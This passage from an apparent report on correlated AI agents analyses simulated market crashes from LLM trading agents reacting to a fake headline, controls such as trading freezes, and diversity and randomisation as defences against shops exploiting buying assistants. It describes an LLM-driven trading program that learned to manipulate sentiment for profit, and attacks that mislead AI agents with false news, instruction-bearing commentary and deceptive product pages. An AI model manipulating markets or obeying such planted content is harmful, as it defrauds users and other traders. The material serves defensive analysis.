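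Every sale is a genuine order that an agent places for its user, so the attacker doesn't need to break into any account or take control of any agent. The headline contains no hidden command, so a prompt injection filter would probably miss it.

Posting a false report to move a share price is fraud, so this attacker is an adversary. But another trader might see the headline, guess that thousands of agents will sell, and bet against the stock. That trader would be a counterparty who profits from the same predictable reaction without lying to anyone.

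The attacker's cost stays the same however many agents read the headline, as in the break-even model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks on AI agents that share an underlying model, though its numbers are only illustrative.

A trading program might also learn to mislead other traders without anyone telling it to. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, simulated a program that learned by trial and error to increase its profits. It could trade a stock and choose how positive or negative an LLM's social media posts about that stock should be. A second program traded on the mood of those posts and many others. When the first program could post, its average profit rose by 50%, and the second program's average loss grew by 14%.

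This is weak evidence that manipulation pays. The first program's average profit rose from about $533 to $803, while the second program's average loss grew only from about $17 to $20, so very little of the extra profit can have come directly from the trader being misled. Profits on most stocks also varied by more than $1,500 between trials, so with 180 trials in each condition, the increase in average profit could be due to chance. Byrd measured these profits on the same data the program had trained on.

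### What happens when the traders differ

Wang and Saxena tested several ways to make the agents less alike. The table shows how often the fake SEC headline caused a crash.

| Change | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None (all agents use DeepSeek) | 92% | 100% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Five investor personas | 4% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
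| Different decision cycles, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the models didn't help because all three sell in response to this headline. It would probably help more against the Associated Press tweet, which Luna mostly didn't react to. Mixing did help when the trigger was a falling price. A large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and by 12.8% with a mixture of models.

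The personas were short instructions telling an agent to act for a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader, a value investor, a cautious retiree or a day trader. With personas, DeepSeek sold on the headline 67% of the time instead of 100%, because the savers and value investors held their shares. At that rate, 200 agents produce 134 sellers, and crashes were uncommon at that number. With 400 agents, 268 sell, which is enough to crash the market. Personas therefore raise the number of agents needed for a crash by about half.

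Personas also introduced a new weakness. Momentum traders sell when prices fall, so the ordinary sale of 120,000 shares led to a crash in every run when the 400 Luna agents had personas and in none when they didn't.

Varying the decision cycles worked best of these changes because it spread the sales over a longer time, but with 600 agents, 97% of runs still crashed. The improvement suggests that the main experiment overstates the danger at a given number of agents, since real agents don't all take four minutes to decide.

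### Freezes, loss limits and stop-losses

Controls that don't rely on the LLM were much more effective. The researchers tested three:

- a trading freeze, which blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall
- a loss limit, which stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position
- a source check, which lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it

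They also tested Limit Up-Limit Down, a US rule that pauses trading in a stock when its price moves too far from its recent average. The next table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
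| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Trading freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The source check works perfectly here because the simulation assumes that no second source confirms the fake headline, but real news sites copy one another. When the check failed for a random half of 400 agents, at least 88% of runs still crashed. Adding the freeze and the loss limit prevented all of those crashes.

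The exchange's trading pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. The pause rule compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes. The agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

The loss limit only works if it makes the agent stop trading. Many investors instead use a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price has fallen by a set amount. When the researchers gave the agents stop-losses at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales pushed the price below more agents' limits and triggered further sales, a flaw that portfolio insurance also had in 1987.

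A freeze could trap people in a stock that has really lost value, so the researchers tested it with true news that cut the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their users did worse than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. One drawback is that the freeze also halted agents in calm markets, on average 0.6 times an hour for 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour for 400 Gemini agents.

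Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published designs for LLM trading agents. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the LLM. Seven have public code, and none of that code enforces a loss limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that don't send orders to a broker, so commercial products may be safer.

### Do more capable models trade more alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that more capable models made more similar trading decisions. They gave seven LLMs 64 market scenarios and compared the part of each model's trading that was not a response to the gap between the stock's price and its true value.

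Capability explained about half of the variation in similarity between pairs of models, and having the same developer made no statistically significant difference. The models' remaining behaviour was so similar that averaging any number of them would remove at most about half of its variance. By the effective-number formula, even a very large group would be equivalent to only about two independent models.

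This is a small study. Its seven models make 21 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in six of them. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four developers, so any seven include only three same-developer pairs. A test with so few pairs could easily miss a real effect, and Kim and colleagues did find one in their much larger comparison of test answers.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which LLM agents traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. When the LLMs had a roughly accurate estimate of the stock's value, the price stayed closer to that value as their share of the market grew. Their similarity helped because they were all correcting the same pricing mistakes.

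The result reversed when every agent read the same false commentary, which said the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only LLM agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral commentary, all three models always traded in the right direction.

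Adding more agents can't average out this error, because they all make the same one. But the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment measures both how far they believe false information and how readily they follow instructions in what they read. It also used one model at a time, so it did not test whether a mix of models would resist the commentary better.

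### When only one company's model is wrong

A false signal might affect only one developer's model, for example if an attacker compromises a source that only that model uses. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compares this case with one in which the signal reaches every model. The simulation covers 20 stocks and AI advisers that manage 5% of the market's value for clients.

When the false signal reached all the models, it lowered share prices by about 1.2%, regardless of how many companies supplied the models. When it reached only one company's model, the size of the drop depended on how many advisers used that model.

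| Share of advisers using the affected model | Fall in share prices |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.05% |
| 40% | 0.67% |
| 10% | 0.19% |

Population diversity therefore protects against a fault in one model but not against a false signal that misleads all of them. It also did not reduce market-wide selling in general. Spreading the advisers equally across ten companies changed Kohli's measure of extreme AI-driven falls by less than 1%.

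In Kohli's simulation, the models' assessments mostly move money from one stock to another. The advisers sell everything at once because of automatic risk rules, such as "hold fewer shares when prices swing more". Giving clients different versions of these rules reduced extreme falls by 52%. Combining this with slower trading and a cap on the advisers' total trading reduced them by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

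Part of this result follows from how Kohli built the simulation. The simulated advisers follow formulas and are not LLMs. Their risk rules don't depend on which company supplies the model, so changing companies can't make the rules more varied. In a real product, the LLM might determine the response to a volatile market, and the choice of model would then matter more. Kohli also took from Ross and colleagues the figure for how similar the models' opinions are, so the two studies don't independently confirm that similarity.

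### Do LLMs follow the crowd?

Some experiments suggest that AI traders could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment but replaced its 32 finance professionals with four LLMs. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and receives a private hint about whether an asset is worth 0 or 100. The hint is right 70% of the time. Traders herd when they ignore their own hint to follow the others.

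The LLMs followed their hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. In the standard versions, the LLMs never herded, even when herding would have been profitable. In one example from Hansen and Lee's 2026 slides, the price was 62 after several other traders had bought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 if its hint was good and 30 if it was bad, ignoring the information in the other traders' purchases. With that information, the asset was worth 96 if the hint was good and 83 if it was bad, so buying was right in either case. When the researchers explained how to maximise profit, the LLMs herded in 47% of decisions.

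These results are consistent with the simulated crashes. Each trader in the Federal Reserve experiment had a separate hint, so traders who trusted their own hints often disagreed. A fake headline gives every trader the same wrong hint, so agents that trust their own information and ignore the crowd will all sell together. Hansen and Lee say that they did not study the risks of a model monoculture.

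Other experiments are less reassuring. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that LLM traders have biases similar to people's, and that these biases together produce familiar market patterns. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concluded that it is hard to predict whether a market with LLM agents will have a price bubble.

### How far the simulations apply to real markets

False reports can move real markets. In 2013, a false Associated Press tweet briefly erased $136 billion of share value, before anyone traded with LLMs. It is much less certain how many AI traders it would take to make such a fall worse.

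Wang and Saxena's market is thinly traded, and a more active one takes more agents to crash. When they made it five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed it in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and react in the same way. Real customers own many different stocks, and some have no shares to sell.

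The simulated agents also couldn't look anything up. A real agent with web access might search for confirmation, as many of Luna's replies recommended. Newer models may also be more sceptical, and TradingAgents already uses a newer one by default. But faster decisions could make the problem worse. The larger outside sale lowered the price by 17.3% when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every four minutes, and by 35.9% when they decided every minute.

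The other traders are unrealistic too. The value traders always know that the stock is worth $100, but real investors would not know at first whether the headline was false, and might wait before buying. Neither Wang and Saxena nor Kohli included traders who learn to anticipate the agents, as some traders in real markets would. As with the oil fund's announced trades, these traders might soften the fall by buying what the agents sell, or deepen it by selling first.

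The numbers of agents in these studies are therefore not forecasts. The case for freezes and loss limits is stronger. In all 15 versions of the market that Wang and Saxena tried, these measures kept the agents from adding more than about one percentage point to any fall.

### What regulators have said and what the rules require

Financial regulators have mostly issued warnings so far. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including some about herding and "correlated trading decisions". The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a report on AI in December 2025. Ross and colleagues cite it for the concern that firms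 with similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

Some rules already require controls like those that worked in the simulations. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the EU, RTS 6 requires algorithmic trading firms to check orders before sending them and to have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders.

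Guidance written specifically for AI agents is less complete. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, note that US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new version leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The EU's markets regulator, by contrast, holds a firm fully responsible for the algorithms it uses, including those supplied by other companies.

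Limits on single orders would probably not stop the crash that Wang and Saxena simulated, because each agent sells only 300 shares, worth about $30,000. The damage comes from hundreds of these ordinary orders within four minutes. A broker with many AI accounts could watch their combined sales, but no broker sees the customers of all the others. Kohli proposes that trading platforms add up their AI clients' trades and share only the total, with random noise to protect individual clients. A regulator could then limit AI trading when the total became dangerously large. In Kohli's simulation, such a limit reduced extreme falls by about 40% if the total covered at least a million clients.

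## Does making the copies different reduce exploitation?

Differences between copies can limit how many people an exploit reaches, or stop it from working on anyone, depending on how the vendor uses those differences. Both benefits shrink quickly when the copies share flaws. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, for example, mixing three AI models gave no protection against a fake headline that worked on all three.

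### Two ways to use four variants

Suppose the vendor has four variants of its buying assistant. With *population diversity*, it gives each variant to a quarter of the users, so an exploit for one variant affects only that quarter. With *layered diversity*, several variants check every purchase, and the assistant pays only if they all approve.

Suppose a dishonest shop writes a series of misleading product pages. Each page has a 1% chance of fooling any given variant, and the variants' mistakes are unrelated.

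| Arrangement | Pages the shop must try, on average | Users a working page reaches |
|---|---|---|
| One variant for everyone | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Four variants, each with a quarter of the users | 25 | usually 250,000 |
| Two variants that must agree | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Four variants that must all agree | 100 million | 1,000,000 |

Population diversity reduces the damage from any one page, but makes it four times as easy to find a page that fools at least one variant. Layered diversity makes a successful page much harder to find, but doesn't limit the damage if the shop finds one. It also costs more to run and blocks honest shops more often. If each variant wrongly rejects 2% of good offers, four layered together wrongly reject almost 8%.

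A shop can get around population diversity by looking for more pages. It needs about 208 attempts, on average, to find a page for each of the four variants, which is only about twice the work it would need without the split. If the shop can tell the variants apart, it can then fool every user by showing each one the page that works on their variant.

The shop can also target the weakest variant. If pages fool one of the four variants 10% of the time, the shop needs only about eight attempts to find a page that fools someone. The victims will usually be that variant's users, who would have been safer if the vendor had given every user one of the other three.

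Layered diversity helps much less when the variants tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1% of pages are confusing and fool each variant half of the time, while ordinary pages fool each variant about 0.5% of the time. Each variant still misjudges about 1% of pages. But about one page in 1,600 now fools all four variants, compared with one in 100 million if their mistakes were independent. If the shop learns to write only confusing pages, about one in 16 will fool all four.

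Ghanem gives a general formula for this, based on a model of software failure by Eckhardt and Lee:

P(both checkers fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + covariance.

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other. For two variants in the example, the formula gives 0.0001 + 0.0024 = 0.0025, so shared difficulty causes nearly all of the joint failures.

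### The argument about Windows

The best-known argument for population diversity is about operating systems. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which had 94% of US consumer sales in 2002, was a danger to society. Spare computers protect an organisation against random faults, but not against an attack that spreads from machine to machine, because the spares have the same flaws. The paper concluded that only a mixture of systems could contain such an attack.

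According to the report, the market was unlikely to produce that mixture. People bought Microsoft Office because everyone else used it, and Office tied them to Windows. The report therefore called on governments to act through their own policies and through rules for critical industries.

The report's publisher, a trade association, had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. According to the digital rights group EDRi, Geer's employer, the security company @stake, fired him and said he had released the report without its approval. *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003) agreed that the Windows monoculture was a security risk, but called the report "strangely unsatisfactory". There is also a practical case for a dominant product, because it costs less per user and more people find and report its bugs.

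Past outbreaks support part of the argument. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a couple of thousand of the roughly 50,000 computers on the early internet. Writing the following year, Clifford Stoll thought it would have disabled all of them if they had run the same version of Unix. By contrast, the Slammer worm infected 75,000 Microsoft database servers that ran identical code, according to Shmatikov's *Address Space Layout Randomization*.

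Variety helps only if it affects the part that contains the flaw. In 2021 a flaw called Log4Shell exposed an estimated hundreds of millions of devices because programs on many different systems used the same free logging component. Shopping assistants that run on different models but take their reviews from one site have the same problem.

These outbreaks show how far a single attack spread, but not whether a more varied internet would have suffered fewer attacks in total. Criminals could have written malware for each system, and the Flashback outbreak on Macs suggests that some would have.

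### Different layouts for one program

In March 2006, Microsoft announced that the next version of Windows, Vista, would randomize the position of code in memory. This would make copies of Windows differ without anyone switching to another product. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer felt "total vindication".

Address randomisation protects against attacks that corrupt a program's memory and make the computer jump to a chosen address. If every copy keeps its code at the same addresses, an attacker can find the right one on their own computer. If the addresses differ between copies, the attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* calls address randomisation the most successful and widely deployed diversity technique.

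Early versions allowed too few positions. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues attacked the Apache web server on a system with 65,536 possible positions. When a wrong guess crashed part of the server, Apache restarted that part with the same layout, so the attackers could rule out positions one at a time. The attack took 216 seconds on average. A critic objected that many other programs would not accept 150 connections at once, as this server did.

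Choosing a new layout after every crash would only double the average number of guesses, from about 32,768 to 65,536. Adding possible positions helps far more. Newer 64-bit computers have room for 2⁴⁰ positions, and with that many the same attack would take more than a century.

Even the weak version would have slowed an attacker down. Breaking into 75,000 such servers one after another would take about six months. A worm could in theory do it in about an hour, because each captured server could attack another, doubling the number captured every 216 seconds. But the worm would also cause tens of thousands of crashes on each server, which would be easy to notice.

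AI vendors can't easily copy this success. Software companies can vary where a program sits in memory with little downside, because users don't care about its position. But a shop that exploits a buying assistant is exploiting how the assistant chooses, which users do care about. The same trick will work on two copies that have different internal numbers but the same preferences. The closest equivalent would be to vary something that doesn't matter to users, such as the order in which each copy reads the offers.

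### Programs written separately

Engineers have used layered diversity for decades in a method called N-version programming. Several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a computer compares the results. Some systems follow the majority. Others stop when the versions disagree. A Swedish railway system, for example, turned its signals red. Similarly, a buying assistant could ask its user when its versions disagree.

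The method works best if separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

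The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the instructions for either mistake.

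Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that critics misdescribed the work. It also cites an earlier survey with similar results, which found common faults in about half of Europe's practical redundant software systems.

AI coding agents make extra versions much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, three programming languages and the original instructions. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million later tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

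Most of these joint failures came from one geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. These programs came from models made by different companies and covered all three languages.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote within each group. Voting reduced the average from 387 failures per million tests to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of the failures before voting. Without it, voting would reduce the average only from about 173 to 123.

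Voting helps even less against an attacker who knows the shared mistake. An input that triggers the mistake defeats about 38% of the single programs and 31% of the voting groups of three.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was 24%. Varying the style of instruction made almost no difference.

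The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The reported scores imply an average correlation of roughly 0.68 on ordinary inputs and 0.77 on edge cases. This matters because an attacker can send only edge cases.

The best second checker may therefore be a conventional tool rather than another AI model. Ghanem points out that conventional tools, such as programs that test for a specific type of error, don't share a language model's blind spots. A simple rule that adds the return fee to every price would stop the shop that hides its fees, even if the assistant's model overlooked them. However, such tools catch only the errors their designers thought of.

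### When every standard measure looks perfect

Common ways of evaluating AI agents can miss this risk entirely. Researchers often measure a group's welfare (its total payoff) and its regret. They may also measure the Nash gap, which is how much an agent could gain if it alone changed its behaviour. *The Clone Game* shows that a population can have the best possible score on all three even when a single exploit works on every member.

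Suppose a million assistants each choose one of two payment services, A or B, and users benefit only if all the assistants choose the same one. If every assistant chooses A, welfare is as high as it can be. No assistant would gain by switching, and none would have done better by always choosing B. But anyone who finds a flaw in how the assistants use A can exploit all of them.

The paper measures this danger by "collision", essentially the chance that two agents take the same action. If each exploit works against exactly one action, an exploit found on one agent works on another whenever both take the same action, so collision equals the transfer rate.

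The proposed remedy is a learning rule called Ecological Mirror Descent (Eco-MD). It builds on a standard no-regret algorithm called Hedge. In outline, it works like this:

1. An agent gives each action a weight and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights.
2. After each round, Hedge multiplies each action's weight by *e*^(η × payoff), where η controls how fast the agent learns.
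3. Eco-MD adds a bonus to the payoff of actions that are rare in the population.
4. Eco-MD also gives each agent an "anonymous private niche", which seems to be a private leaning towards certain actions.

Suppose action A earns $1 and action B earns 90 cents. With Hedge, all the agents eventually choose A. Now suppose each action also earns a bonus of 20 cents times the share of agents that choose the other action. When 75% choose A, its bonus is 5 cents and B's is 15 cents, so both are worth $1.05 and the population stays there. An exploit against A then works on 75% of the agents instead of all of them, and the average payoff, excluding the bonus, falls from $1 to 97.5 cents.

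The private niche matters because identical agents with identical bonuses would all change their behavior together. *The Symmetry Trap* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues) studies this problem in games where agents do better by acting differently. For example, suppose two assistants each want a kettle, and two shops have one left each. If the assistants always choose between the shops with the same probabilities, they can do no better than pick at random, and they will pick the same shop half of the time.

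Across six simple games, Eco-MD reduced the attack success rate from 0.613 to 0.472 and collision from 0.569 to 0.430 compared with Hedge, while keeping 94% of Hedge's welfare. By the effective-number formula, a large population using Eco-MD is equivalent to about 2.3 independent variants, up from about 1.8 with Hedge.

That is a real improvement, but an attacker who still succeeds 47% of the time has lost only 23% of the expected income. This would deter only attackers who were already close to breaking even. The games are also far simpler than shopping, and a trick such as a hidden return fee can work whichever kettle an assistant prefers. The paper proves that agents keep a no-regret guarantee, apart from an added term, if the bonus fades over time. But as the bonus fades, the agents might go back to choosing the same action as each other.

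### Why deployers choose the same system

Each deployer may have good reason to choose the same system as the others, even if variety would help everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen even without an attacker. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same applicants, and each can use either its own human evaluators or a shared algorithm.

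Suppose one of three applicants would earn a firm $72,000 and the other two would earn it nothing. Half of the time, human evaluators rank the strong applicant first, and otherwise they rank all three at random. Two-thirds of the time, the algorithm ranks the strong applicant first, and otherwise it ranks all three at random. The firms hire in random order. The table shows one firm's average earnings.

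| | Other firm uses people | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses people** | $33,000 | $30,000 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | $38,000 | $32,000 |

Each firm earns more with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and earn $32,000 each. Each would have earned $33,000 if both had kept their human evaluators.

The firms lose because they no longer get a second opinion. With human evaluators, the second firm makes a fresh judgement if the first has missed the strong applicant, and the chance that one of them hires that applicant is 11 in 12. With the algorithm, the second firm uses the same wrong ranking as the first, and the chance falls to 8 in 9. But in this example, both firms are better off sharing the algorithm if it ranks the applicants correctly more than three-quarters of the time.

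The result depends on firms competing for the same few candidates. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, find that firms with a shared algorithm pursue the same high-scoring candidates if they follow it naively. This competition gives a firm a reason to pursue other candidates.

Attackers also change the incentives by making a popular system more dangerous to use. Suppose assistant A is worth $1 more to each user than its rivals, and an exploit that takes $2 from each of A's users is profitable only if A has more than 25,000 of them. The 25,001st user gains $1 but exposes the other 25,000 to a loss of $2 each.

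Unlike the firms in the hiring example, A's users would now be better off switching to an assistant too small to be worth attacking. If people could see their losses, they might spread out across many assistants on their own. But few will notice a $2 overpayment, and those who do may not know that another assistant would have avoided it.

### Who would pay for variety?

The break-even model gives a rough test of whether a vendor should pay for more variants. If an exploit earns *g* from each of *N* users and costs *C* to develop, the vendor needs about *Ng*/*C* variants to make attacks unprofitable. If each variant costs *D* to build and support, the total cost is *NgD*/*C*. Users can lose at most *Ng*, so the variants are worth their cost only if *D* is less than *C*, meaning that a variant costs less to build and support than an exploit for it costs to develop.

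Address randomisation easily passes this test because generating a new layout takes almost no computation, but training a separate AI model probably doesn't. A vendor can create cheaper variants by changing a model's instructions, but Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that these will often share the original's flaws.

A vendor also has little reason to pay for variety if its users bear the losses, but would have more if it had to refund them. Large customers could insist on variety when they buy, as Geer and colleagues wanted governments to do. In *Position* (2025), Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediation between AI agents, because agents designed to suit their individual owners can leave everyone worse off. An anonymous proposal, *Monoculture-Resistant Diversity Enforcement System for Agent-Facing Recommendation Platforms*, would have platforms report how concentrated agents' choices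 are and stagger recommendations when agents start to herd.

Buyers also need to know whether two systems actually differ. Ghanem argues that having separate vendors is weak evidence of this, and proposes measuring how much more often two systems fail together than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose an assistant accepts 5% of the bad offers in a test, and a second model that checks its choices misses 10% of bad offers overall. If their failures were independent, 0.5% of bad offers would get past both. If the checker instead misses 40% of the bad offers the assistant accepted, 2% get past both, which is four times the independent rate.

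An auditor would have to repeat this test whenever either model changed. The ratio also depends on which bad offers the auditor chooses. Because it is an average, it can hide a single trick that always works on both systems, so the auditor should also test directly whether exploits that work on one system also work on the other.

Ghanem also suggests that developers disclose how much their training data overlap. A rule could similarly require companies to name the model each product runs on. This would help customers avoid buying two products that run on the same model, but it would also tell attackers which products their exploit might work on. Vendors could reduce that risk by naming the model only to auditors and large customers, in confidence, although attackers may still be able to identify it by testing the product.

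## Does deliberate randomness reduce exploitation?

An assistant that makes some of its choices at random is harder to exploit, though exploiters can usually still gain something. Randomness works only if the vendor chooses the right probabilities and outsiders can't learn the result of each draw in advance. Language models are bad at randomising on their own, and giving them a random number generator solves only part of the problem.

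### A guard and two warehouses

In matching pennies, the best mixed strategy reduces a player's expected loss to zero. The minimax theorem doesn't guarantee this for every game, so a player who chooses the best possible probabilities may still lose on average.

Suppose one guard protects two warehouses, which hold goods worth $300,000 and $100,000, but can be at only one at a time. A thief who has watched for weeks knows how often the guard is at each, and will try to rob one. The thief gets nothing if the guard is there.

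If the guard is at the larger warehouse with probability *p*, the thief expects $300,000 × (1 − *p*) from robbing it and $100,000 × *p* from the smaller one. The guard does best by making these equal, which gives *p* = 75%.

| Guard's policy | Thief's best response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the larger warehouse | Rob the smaller | $100,000 |
| At each half of the time | Rob the larger | $150,000 |
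| At the larger 75% of the time | Rob either | $75,000 |
| The same, but the thief learns each day's draw | Rob the unguarded one | $150,000 |

No policy can guarantee an average loss below $75,000, because a thief who robs the larger warehouse a quarter of the time and the smaller one otherwise will get that much wherever the guard stands.

Randomness therefore reduces the loss by only a quarter in this example. A guard who splits the time evenly does worse than one who never moves, and so does a guard whose random choices leak.

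A buying assistant has the same problem if it has time for only one check per purchase. Suppose a hidden return fee costs a user $3 on average, and forged reviews cost $1. An assistant that always checks for fees loses $1 per purchase to forged reviews. One that checks for fees 75% of the time and for forged reviews 25% loses an average of 75 cents to either trick. With a million users, an attacker's income falls from $1 million to $750,000, which is still far more than the $50,000 it might cost to develop the exploit.

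### Fresh draws and fixed draws

The vendor could have each copy draw again for every purchase, or it could draw once when it sets up each copy, so that 750,000 copies always check fees and 250,000 always check reviews. In both cases, three-quarters of the copies are checking fees at any moment, so a shop that deals with each user once and knows nothing about them takes 75 cents on average.

The two designs differ once a shop can test a particular user's copy. With fixed draws, the shop may learn from a single earlier sale which check that copy runs. It can then show forged reviews to copies that check fees and hide fees from copies that check reviews. This gains it an average of 0.75 × $1 + 0.25 × $3 = $1.50, twice as much as before. With fresh draws, the shop can learn only the probabilities from earlier sales, and knowing them doesn't help it.

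Fresh draws also fail if an outsider can reproduce them. Programs usually calculate random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed. If every copy used the same seed, a shop could run its own copy to see what all the others would check next. A seed that is easy to guess is nearly as bad. Suppose each copy uses its start time, in whole seconds, as its seed. A shop that knows this time to within a minute has 60 seeds to try, and can almost always identify the right one after watching about 15 purchases. Operating systems provide random number generators that resist this kind of guessing.

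Fresh draws also let an attacker keep trying. A hidden fee gets past the assistant in a quarter of purchases. If a shop can make the same offer to the same user ten times without penalty, the chance that the fee gets through at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". It reports a test of a defence that adds random noise to an image several times before classifying it. A version that always gave the same answer to the same image was more robust against an attacker who just resubmitted each image.

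If the vendor bans any shop that a copy catches, that shop can't try again with the other copies. The vendor then benefits from having a million copies, because one discovery protects them all. On average, a shop that hides fees succeeds 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 times before a copy catches it, and a shop that forges reviews succeeds three times. They take an average of $1 and $3 in total, respectively, instead of up to $1 million. An assistant that always checked fees would never catch the shop that forges reviews.

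A real shop would do better than this, because many purchases happen at once, checks miss some tricks, and a banned shop can reopen under another name. But even if the assistant checked only 1% of purchases, it would catch a recognisable trick after an average of 99 successes. Random checks may therefore be more useful for discovering exploits than for blocking them.

### Patrols at airports and ports

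Security forces have used random schedules based on this theory for almost two decades. *Deployed ARMOR protection* describes the system that Los Angeles International Airport adopted in August 2007. ARMOR randomises the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. Staff can override the schedule, and ARMOR warns them if their changes make it too predictable.

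According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the airport police seized more guns and drugs after they started using ARMOR, and they kept using it for another ten years. But attacks on airports are so rare that it is hard to tell whether the system prevented any. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reported that officers had less discretion over which cars to stop under ARMOR, so they searched airport employees more often.

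The US Coast Guard began using a similar system in Boston in April 2011. Analysts gave each target in the port a value, based on the deaths and economic damage that an attack might cause (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*). The program estimates how likely each possible patrol is to stop an attack on each target, and from this it calculates how often to use each patrol. It assumes that attackers watch the patrols before they act, but don't always choose the best target.

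Before the change, the Coast Guard patrolled much less on one day of the week than on the others, and didn't consistently visit the most valuable targets more often than others. Both problems disappeared afterwards. A team that played the role of attackers judged the new patrols a better deterrent. Crews also reported more illegal activity, although they had no additional boats or staff. But the crews received better guidance on how to patrol at about the same time, which may explain some of the improvement. The evaluation had no data on real attacks.

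No patrol started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days, which is about what chance would produce, though it made some users doubt that the schedule was random. If 60 patrols each start at a random hour, a given hour goes unused with probability (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 8%, so on average about two of the 24 hours should be missing.

Smaller offences are easier to study because they are common. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes trials on the Los Angeles Metro as the largest field evaluation of security games up to that time. In a 21-day trial of ticket checks, officers caught an average of 15.5 fare evaders with schedules based on game theory and 9.6 with uniformly random schedules. Both kinds of schedule were random, so the trial measured the benefit of using game theory to set the probabilities. It didn't test whether random patrols catch more people than predictable ones.

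### Random timing in markets

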